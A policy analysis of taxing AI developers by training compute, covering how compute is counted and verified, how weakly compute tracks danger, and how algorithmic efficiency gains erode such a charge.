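Errors of this size matter more for a charge than for the thresholds the study addressed. Regulators set thresholds in powers of ten, so mistaking a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 seldom changes how they classify the model. Under a linear charge with no threshold, the same mistake doubles the bill. The European Commission lets developers choose their own method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer free to put any figure in that range on its tax return would choose the lowest. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20 percent of the compute. Under a threshold this reduces paperwork, but under a charge it could also cut the bill by up to 20 percent.

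Timing is less of a problem. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer finalizes its chips and training plan in the last days or weeks before the main run, which then takes two to six months. A government could collect a deposit on the planned compute and correct the bill when training ends. This would work less well if a developer trained a model continuously, since the run would have no clear beginning or end. In that case, an annual bill for all new training would make more sense than Trout's fee per run.

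### Which operations belong to a model?

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used to train a model. The Commission and Erben and colleagues interpret this differently in places:

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Excluded if the data could train other models |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Excluded | Excluded |
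| Failed or exploratory experiments | Excluded | Excluded |
| Training models that are then merged into one | Counts | Counts, with any shared training included once |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. Compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data doesn't count, since a developer may be unable to tell that data from human writing. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute for any reusable synthetic data, so that a developer that makes its own data is treated like one that buys it. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. For a risk charge, the Commission's rule seems better where the records exist,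 because under the exclusion developers could shift compute from training to data generation and pay less for the same model.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Excluding the teacher's training compute from the student's total avoids charging for it again with each new student, which is reasonable if someone has already paid the charge on the teacher. But if the charge applied only to models that reach the market, a developer could keep a teacher of 10^27 FLOP for internal use, release a student of 10^25 FLOP and pay only for the student's compute, which is 1 percent of the teacher's. To prevent this, a charge on training would need to cover unreleased models.

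Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about the boundary. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. The attempts can use far more compute than the adjustments. Erben and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the adjustments would miss more than 99 percent of that compute. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts, because they depend on the model's state at that moment and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, which also suggests counting the attempts. However, it excludes the training of separate models that score the attempts.

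Failed experiments are excluded because they don't change the final model, although researchers may learn from them. The Commission also explicitly excludes exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. A compute charge would therefore encourage developers to use exempt compute for research that reduces the compute they are charged for.

The Commission also excludes safety tests, which makes sense for a charge because the government would not want to make testing more expensive. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, however, because the same techniques often make a model more capable, and regulators would struggle to separate the two effects. A charge may not discourage safety training much anyway. They estimate that one method for training a model to give responses people prefer took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a 405-billion-parameter model, which would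 add $100 to the charge at a rate of $2 million per 10^25 FLOP.

A compute count designed to classify models can be wrong for a charge, most clearly when developers modify existing models. Under the Commission's rules, a developer that builds on existing parameters must include the compute that went into them. This helps regulators recognize a powerful model regardless of who made the final changes. But if ten companies each adapted the same open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), a charge on cumulative compute would collect for the original training ten times, in addition to the original developer's own payment. With Sammet and Wale's subtraction, each company would pay only for the compute it adds.

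### Checking a declared total

Officials could compare a developer's hardware and parameter estimates with each other and with the electricity used during training. They could also ask cloud companies, which already keep billing records, how much computing the developer bought. These records would give an upper limit, since the developer may have used some of that computing for other work. They would be less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

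A model's performance provides another check on its declared compute. Larger training runs tend to produce better results, so officials could investigate a model that does surprisingly well for the compute declared. But an honest developer with unusually efficient methods would look the same as one that had underreported its compute.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence of a false report. This might be enough to enforce a threshold, but under a linear charge, a developer could declare half its compute, pass the test and pay only half of what it owed. A tax authority would need something closer to a financial audit, with access to chip logs and invoices and protection for employees who report fraud. Even then, much of the evidence would come from the developer. Erben and colleagues note that fully independent verification would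 require access to the hardware.

### Undeclared runs and training abroad

When a company declares a training run, officials know whom to question and have a figure to test. To be confident that no runs go undeclared, they would have to know about everyone with enough chips to carry one out. Erben and colleagues discuss requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, as banks do under money-laundering rules, and keeping a register of large computing clusters. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size could complete the 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP run above in 25 days.

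These measures are practical only while large training runs need large clusters, which few organizations have. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding undeclared computing capacity becomes harder as the amount needed for a dangerous model falls.

Many of the chips are also outside any one government's reach. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so EU officials would need other countries' help to check records there. Albrecht expects a compute tax imposed only by the United States to drive training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or wherever taxes are lower and electricity is cheaper. Because a trained model is a set of files, a developer who trained one abroad wouldn't have to ship a product home, as a steelmaker would.

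A government can reduce this incentive by charging for a model when it enters the domestic market, wherever it was trained. The EU already applies its rules for general-purpose models to companies that place such models on the European market, and New York's administrative payment applies to developers that deploy or operate frontier models in the state. Mowshowitz argues that once a model is in use, officials can ask whether anyone paid the tax on it. The government could credit charges paid in other countries so that developers don't pay twice.

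A charge on models entering a country's market doesn't cover a model that its developer both trains and uses abroad. That model could still cause a pandemic or a cyberattack in the country that imposed the charge. Covering it would take an agreement with the country where the training happens, whose government has a reason to refuse if untaxed training brings in investment.

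## How closely does training compute track the danger of a model?

A government could count every training operation correctly and still charge developers the wrong amounts, because the harm comes from what a model can do and how people use it. More compute usually makes a model more capable in general, which usually makes it better at dangerous tasks, which usually raises the expected harm. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote the Centre for the Governance of AI's defense of compute as an initial filter, describe a similar chain and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of the correlations in the chain is perfect.

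The errors compound over the three steps from compute to harm. If each relationship is linear with an R² of 0.7, and the errors at each step are unrelated to anything earlier in the chain, the R² from compute to harm is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. That is only slightly higher than the 0.29 that Jacobsen and colleagues found between cars' fuel-economy ratings and their lifetime carbon emissions.

### From compute to general ability

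Training compute predicts a model's loss very well. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. If a model gives the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its loss on that word is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. At one in two, the loss is about 0.7. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models that clearly show lower loss with larger training runs. They describe the correlation between compute and scores averaged over many tasks as weak, and they don't consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on any single task.

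*Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Above that, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the rise is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Under a charge proportional to compute, a developer would pay ten times as much for the 12-point gain on GPQA Diamond. That would be right if the gain made the model about ten times as dangerous, but the test doesn't measure danger.

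*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores, or 45 percent among major developers. Some of the rest came from techniques particular to one company and some from progress shared across the field, but a large part was specific to individual models.

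Models trained with similar compute can differ greatly in capability. After allowing for the developer and the release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times more effectively than those at the 10th. A charge based on compute could therefore be 41 times higher for one model than for another with the same score.

Compute seems to explain more of a model's performance at the frontier. The same researchers attribute 77 percent of the best model's performance to compute in the earliest part of their data and 88 percent in the latest, a period in which the best model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold. But a risk charge also has to distinguish large models from one another. A tenfold increase in compute tripled the odds of a correct answer in the smaller half of the major developers' models, but multiplied them by only 1.6 in the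 larger half. The compute figures for several proprietary models are also outside estimates.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, collected examples of small models beating much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for instance, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent of the parameters. This is weaker evidence about compute than the 41-fold spread, since Mertens and colleagues controlled for compute directly. A model with 8 billion parameters uses as much training compute as one with 176 billion if its developer trains it on 22 times as much text.

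Compute seems to be best at predicting a model's potential. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of models that developers had trained further after pre-training, the long initial run on text. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, this ceiling is 54 percent on the difficult mathematics problems. The ceiling rose consistently with compute, but among base models without the further training, larger ones often scored below smaller ones. On four of six benchmarks, ceilings estimated from earlier models also fitted later ones well, though the mathematics ceiling kept rising over time.

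For an open-weight model, potential may be the right thing to charge for, because anyone who downloads the model can try to make it reach its full potential. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the version people can use matters more, and a charge on compute would overstate the danger of a poorly trained one.

### Reinforcement learning and computation during use

A developer can improve a model a great deal after pre-training without using much more compute. Heim and Koessler report that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. At the earlier rate of $2 million per 10^25 FLOP, with no exemption, a run of 10^26 FLOP incurs a charge of $20 million and the fine-tuning adds $200,000. A developer who instead made the run five times larger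 to get the same improvement would owe another $80 million.

Reinforcement learning has taken a growing share of training compute. Erben and colleagues put the post-training share at about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length, and judge that its reasoning improved out of proportion to the compute used. A model with only 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a mathematics test after extra training that used about 2 percent as much compute as its original training. Small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so pre-training remains a foundation for later techniques.

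Even a complete count of training operations leaves out computation during use. A model can work through a problem at length before it answers, or try many answers and pick one. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computation could make a model below a training-compute threshold as capable as models above it, though a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. A charge on training compute would be the same whether users wanted a quick reply or left the model working for days. Adding the extra computation to the base would make the charge depend on how people use the model.

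According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computation during use. Larger initial training runs still help. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Developers expanded reinforcement learning and computation during use at about the same time, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

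This weakens the reassuring result about the frontier, because Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis. When they added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest influence.

### From general ability to dangerous ability

Models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same domain and 0.68 between tests in different domains. Squaring 0.68 gives 0.46, so a model's rank in one domain typically accounts for a bit less than half the variation in its rank in another. Even that may overstate the link, because some comparisons include models released years apart, and a much newer model will usually score higher on almost any test.

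Dangerous ability can also rise abruptly while general ability rises smoothly. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack 12 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 82 percent of the time. Heim and Koessler note that some apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring of this kind. That scoring may suit a charge, since an attack that fails at the last step may hurt nobody. A flat rate on compute would then charge too much before the jump and too little after it. Hooker thinks researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so officials couldn't count on knowing where the jump would come.

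How much danger a given amount of compute implies also depends on a model's subject matter. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) points out that the revoked 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations for most models but at 10^23 for models using biological sequence data. If the two thresholds reflected roughly equal concern, a single rate would charge biological models far too little. At $2 million per 10^25 FLOP, a general model at its threshold would owe $20 million, while a biological model at its threshold would owe $20,000.

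### From dangerous ability to expected harm

Two models with the same dangerous abilities can carry very different risks. Heim and Koessler list several reasons, including how many people are willing and able to misuse AI, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Training compute does not measure any of these factors, the developer's choices about safeguards and access, or differences in how models of similar ability behave.

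Greater ability can raise some risks and lower others. More capable models may be used more widely and relied on more, which makes their failures more serious. But they may also make fewer mistakes and be harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Heim and Koessler don't think anyone has the data to say which effect is larger.

### What suits a filter and what suits a price

Heim and Koessler argue for using compute even though capability evaluations and risk estimates track danger better, because those are harder to carry out and come later. Hooker replies that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed threshold, and that no policy has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker prefers a threshold that moves with the models released each year and an index that combines several measures.

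The missing justification for the threshold is a serious problem for a filter, which depends on a sensible threshold, but not for a linear charge that has none. Models that are unusually weak for their compute are a bigger problem for a charge than for a filter, because no later evaluation corrects the amount charged. A small, dangerous model is a problem for both, since it falls below the filter's threshold and its developer pays only a small charge.

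Heim and Koessler point out that, with fixed methods, a developer can't cut compute much without making the model less capable. This matters more for a charge than for a filter, because a developer trying to reduce the bill would also tend to reduce the danger. But a charge on every operation also rewards developers for finding better methods, which let them cut compute without reducing the danger.

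Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger requirements that are cheaper and easier to reverse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes registration rules, where a poor proxy does little damage, from rules that restrict how developers deploy models. Restrictions need careful analysis of costs and benefits, although compute may be the only workable measure until governments can evaluate models well. A charge of hundreds of millions of dollars is much closer to a restriction than to registration. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safety measures based on compute if regulators can lift them later. The equivalent for a charge would be a deposit that the government refunds if the model turns out to be harmless.

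### Should the first developer pay more than the tenth?

A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal wanted to charge only for models near the frontier. The commenter argued that a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much damage as one, so it makes sense to charge each of them at the same rate, but that the first AI developer to reach a new level adds most of the risk. As an illustration, the commenter suggested a levy on models with at least 30 percent as many parameters as the largest one, rising with the distance above that threshold. The commenter admitted that the argument rests on an intuition that might not survive further thought.

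How much the first and the tenth developer each add to the existing risk depends on how the harm comes about:

| Source of harm | Added by the first developer | Added by the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the models would tell a terrorist everything needed | All of it | None |
| Each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster | 1 percentage point | 0.91 percentage points |
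| Nine developers have strong safeguards and the tenth publishes its model without any | Very little | Most of it |

Only the top row supports the commenter. In the middle row, the tenth developer adds slightly less because one of the others may already have caused the disaster. The bottom row reverses the commenter's conclusion and seems quite realistic, because someone turned away by nine companies needs only one to agree. Theft is similar, since every company that holds a dangerous model is another target.

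*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a mathematical model of developers racing to build a powerful system. In one version, every developer can cause a disaster. In the other, only the winner of the race can, so ten equally careful developers create no more risk than one. The second version might suit a disaster that only the most advanced system could cause, such as an AI taking control of critical infrastructure. It doesn't suit bioterrorism, because a model well behind the leader could still be good enough to help with an attack.

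Even in the top row, the first developer may owe less than it seems. Suppose an ability creates $2 billion of expected harm a year, and a rival would have reached it six months later anyway. The first developer adds $1 billion of expected harm by making the ability available six months earlier.

A charge tied to the frontier would also exempt dangerous models once much larger ones existed. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. If the largest model grows at that rate and the commenter's 30 percent rule applies to compute, a developer could copy last year's largest model and pay nothing, because the copy would use only 25 percent as much compute as this year's largest. The copy would be as capable as the original, and it would be less dangerous only if people had built defenses in the meantime, which Erben and colleagues think can happen.

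A relative measure makes more sense for deciding which models to examine. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, where unfamiliar abilities are likely to appear first. The same reasoning could justify a surcharge on models near the frontier for risks nobody has seen yet, but it is a poor reason to exempt all other models from the charge.

### Safety work uses compute too

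A charge on every operation makes safety work more expensive, because developers use compute to train models to refuse dangerous requests and to study how they behave. It could still make the models safer overall if it reduced work on capabilities by enough. Jensen and colleagues work out when this would happen. Each developer in their model buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

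*p = B × X_p^β*

*s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)*

*X_p* and *X_s* are the compute spent on performance and safety, and *p* is the resulting performance. *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* are constants. *β* measures how quickly performance improves with compute, and *α* does the same for safety. *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning the race, but every developer loses if there is a disaster.

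When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*. If both kinds of spending are multiplied by *c*, performance is multiplied by *c^β* and *s* by *c^(α − θβ)*. That last exponent is negative when *θ* is greater than *α/β*, so cutting both kinds of spending then makes the system safer.

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1, and a charge leads developers to halve all their compute. If *θ* is 1.5, the exponent is −0.25 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 90 to about 91.5 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25 and the chance falls to about 88 percent. Halving compute would probably take a large charge. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, so a $2 million charge would raise that cost by 29 percent.

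Nobody knows whether *θ* is greater than *α/β*. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence that performance follows a formula like theirs, but much less evidence that safety does. They also assumed that compute is the only input, that developers know everything about one another, and that nobody can enter or leave the race. The last assumption leaves out one of the main effects a charge might have, which is to make a developer abandon a dangerous project.

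The results are less clear-cut when the developers differ. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping a weaker developer catch up tends to make a disaster more likely, because closely matched competitors cut corners on safety. A charge on only the leader could also narrow the gap, which is another reason for caution about charging by distance from the frontier. However, the charge might also slow the leader down.

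Exempting safety work would require officials to separate it from other training, and an outside check could be hard to get. According to the website Globaia, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR, an independent evaluator, had reached any conclusions. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the race model, Jensen doubts that changing the price of compute is an especially promising way to improve safety, and expects that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

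## What do algorithmic efficiency gains do to a compute-based charge?

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If a government sets a fixed price per operation, it charges less each year for the same dangerous capability, even if the price was right at the start.

### How quickly the charge falls

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year. An ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C/g^t* in *t* years, and a charge at a flat rate per FLOP falls in proportion. A tenfold fall takes log 10 / log *g* years. The table uses the earlier rate of $2 million per 10^25 FLOP, with no exemption, for an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The first developer to reach it owes $20 million.

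| Yearly fall in compute (*g*) | Charge after one year | Charge after two years | Years until the ability takes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6.7 million | $2.2 million | 2.1 |
| 16 | $1.25 million | $78,000 | 0.8 |
| 60 | $333,000 | $5,600 | 0.6 |

With a threshold, the charge for training a given ability eventually falls to zero. If runs below 10^26 FLOP are exempt, an ability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP can be trained free of charge after about 18 months at *g* = 3 and in less than five months at *g* = 60.

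Efficiency gains erode the convex schedules that Mowshowitz favours faster than linear or concave ones. If the charge is proportional to *C^β*, the charge on a fixed ability is divided by *g^β* each year. At *g* = 3, that charge falls by 89 percent in a year if it rises with the square of compute, 67 percent if it is linear, and 42 percent if it rises with the square root.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

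The most widely cited estimate comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's finding that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 each year, which people usually round to three.

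Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and more tests. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability for 179 models and assumed that

*ability = k × ln(compute) + b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result depends heavily on *k*, which differed a lot between the three families.

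A more direct method is to find the smallest training run that has reached a given score and measure how quickly that record falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, did this for a series of score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold.

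Anson Ho later reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's best guess is that the total training compute needed to reach a given capability, including post-training, falls tenfold each year, but Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

The newest estimate is much lower. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models from scratch with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same benchmark score.

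| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range given | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Scher | Smallest run to reach a score, 2023–2025 | 16- or 60-fold | 2 to 200, around the overall guess of 20 | 0.8 or 0.6 years |
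| Ho's review | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| Patel and Han | Small models, pre-training, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | 5.1 years |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that somebody has already achieved. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. Scher expects catch-up to be faster in some respects, because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up erodes a charge on an existing ability, so Scher's question about catch-up is the right one here.

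Scher's estimate is also the noisiest. The yearly fall ranged from about twofold at one score level to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on Scher's post argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable. The commenter added that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute when they run. When Scher removed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, the weighted average dropped from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Asked for a forecast, the commenter still predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year on Scher's measure, but expected that measure to overstate real catch-up.

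How much the compute requirement falls also depends on which developers the researchers include. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run that reached a modest score on their broad exam, a score that a model had first passed by January 2023. By early 2025, the compute needed had fallen 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. The larger number is more worrying because a terrorist would care about the smallest run by anyone. However, a model with that score probably wouldn't help a terrorist much.

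Price comparisons can overstate how fast efficiency gains erode a compute-based charge. The small open model nanochat matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, and costs about $73 to train instead of $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that this 600-fold saving might come from a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, fivefold from better learning algorithms and eightfold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, and together they cut it 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. A charge on operations would have eroded at that rate, while a charge on training expenditure would have eroded faster, in line with the full 600-fold saving.

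Algorithmic efficiency may also improve faster for some abilities than for others. Zhang and colleagues found stable score ceilings on most of their benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly gain for every ability, but the ceiling for mathematics kept rising. A compute-based charge could therefore keep most of its usefulness for one dangerous ability while quickly losing it for another. Nobody has made comparable estimates for the abilities that matter most, such as help with biological weapons.

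### Better data and distillation

Patel and Han's experiment measures the gains from better data separately from the gains from better model design and training methods. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over six years, and better design and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on a far larger collection of web pages, filtered by a program trained to predict which text improves a model.

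Anyone can download these datasets, so later developers get the saving without doing the research. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Their largest runs also used ten million times less compute than 10^26 FLOP, so their result is weak evidence about frontier models.

Distillation can cut training compute by much more in one step. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute, according to Ho's review. If the charge didn't count the teacher's compute, the student's developer would pay about 3 percent of what the teacher's training would incur.

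Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing ability, but somebody has to train the teacher model first, and a government could have charged for that run. This limits how far distillation can erode a compute-based charge, whereas better algorithms and data have no such limit. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for a similar reason, because the student model's compute figure leaves out some of the work that went into it. Scher included them because developers who follow the leaders will use whatever models are available. Scher's choice seems better for a risk charge. If the student is less well guarded than the teacher, or its developer publishes its parameters, most of the danger may come from the student, and a charge already paid on the teacher gives the student's developer no reason to be careful.

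### Gains that grow with scale

A single value of *g* also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute on small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. Most of the improvements tested, such as better optimizers and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute, and the savings didn't seem to grow with scale.

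The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers were 7.9 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute levels of 2023, the gain was 352-fold. A later change in how developers divide compute between a model's size and its training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, added another 3.7-fold. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. (An earlier version, summarized in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, gave 91 percent, at 2025 compute levels.)

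Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Their estimate relies on a very long extrapolation, from experiments that used at most about 10^18 FLOP to a result for 10^22 FLOP. They also didn't test the effect of better data, and their study stops before the rise of reasoning models.

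If they are right, some of the measured progress is a poor guide to how quickly a compute-based charge will fall. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else. As they built larger models, the transformers' advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing, and a study that used LSTMs for comparison would have reported rapid progress every year. But an ability that a transformer first reached with 10^24 FLOP would still have taken 10^24 FLOP, so the charge on it wouldn't have fallen. The 2024 estimate is open to this objection. Scher's is much less so, because it compares the compute that real models used to reach the same score.

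Scale-dependent efficiency gains could also erode the charge unevenly. If a new method saves 80 percent of the compute on a run of 10^24 FLOP and 98 percent on one of 10^26, the charge for the same capability falls fivefold for the smaller model and 50-fold for the larger one. The charge would shrink most for the large models it is mainly meant to cover.

### Leaders pay more while followers pay less

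Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that continues, the leading developer's bill will rise while the charge for training a model with any given existing ability falls. The table applies the same flat rate to a leader that starts with a training run of 10^26 FLOP and to followers that only want to match that first model.

| Year | Leader's newest model | Matching the first model, *g* = 3 | Matching the first model, *g* = 10 |
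|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $100 million | $6.7 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $500 million | $2.2 million | $200,000 |
| 3 | $2.5 billion | $740,000 | $20,000 |

A government that looked only at revenue might think the charge was working well and miss how little trailing developers owe. A developer who stays two years behind the leader would owe 1/225 as much as the leader at *g* = 3 and 1/2,500 as much at *g* = 10. This is reasonable if nearly all the risk comes from the newest models, but it is a serious failure if a model that could help someone build a biological weapon in year 0 is just as dangerous in year 3, when many more organizations can afford to train such a model.

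Leading developers wouldn't always pay more for each new model. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Under a flat charge per unit of compute, OpenAI would have paid less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

### The charge itself encourages efficiency

Erben and colleagues expect compute thresholds to push research towards methods that save compute. A charge on every operation would do this more consistently, because it rewards savings of any size, even those that leave a model just as dangerous. They also worry that developers would abandon useful techniques that need a lot of compute. One example is merging two separately trained models, which adds their training compute together without a proportional increase in abilities.

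Developers already have a strong reason to save compute because they pay for it. At 2024 prices, the $2 million charge makes each saving worth 29 percent more. That percentage would grow as hardware improves. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys about 30 percent more operations each year. At that rate, the same charge would make each saving worth 63 percent more after three years.

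*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead developers to design algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Those are the algorithms a government would least want to encourage, because they help people who have few chips and are hard to find.

However, a large enough charge could also slow efficiency research. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers may need large runs both to discover which methods scale well and to benefit from them. A charge that stopped the largest runs from growing might therefore delay some of the gains that would later erode it. Nobody has measured whether this delay would outweigh the incentive to save compute, but a modest charge seems unlikely to stop the largest runs from growing and would still reward every saving.

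### Charging for effective compute

The most direct fix is to charge for effective compute, as in Trout's indemnity fee, by multiplying the compute used by how much more efficient methods have become since a reference date. If methods have become five times more efficient, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26 FLOP, and its developer pays the charge that an equally capable model would have incurred at the reference date.

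Someone then has to determine the efficiency gain. At $2 million per 10^25 effective FLOP, the developer of a 10^25 FLOP training run three years after the reference date owes $7.7 million if methods improve 1.57-fold a year, as in Patel and Han's small-scale experiment. It owes $54 million if they improve threefold a year, and $2 billion if they improve tenfold. All three rates come from serious attempts to measure or judge the same broad trend.

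The measured efficiency gain also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that use only part of their network for each token. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. A law would need to specify the reference method and vary the efficiency factor with the size of the run.

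An agency could measure the efficiency gain from a new technique by training models with and without it. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might fund such experiments, but say they are prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. Smaller experiments would miss gains that appear only in large runs. The agency would also need to know about techniques that developers keep secret.

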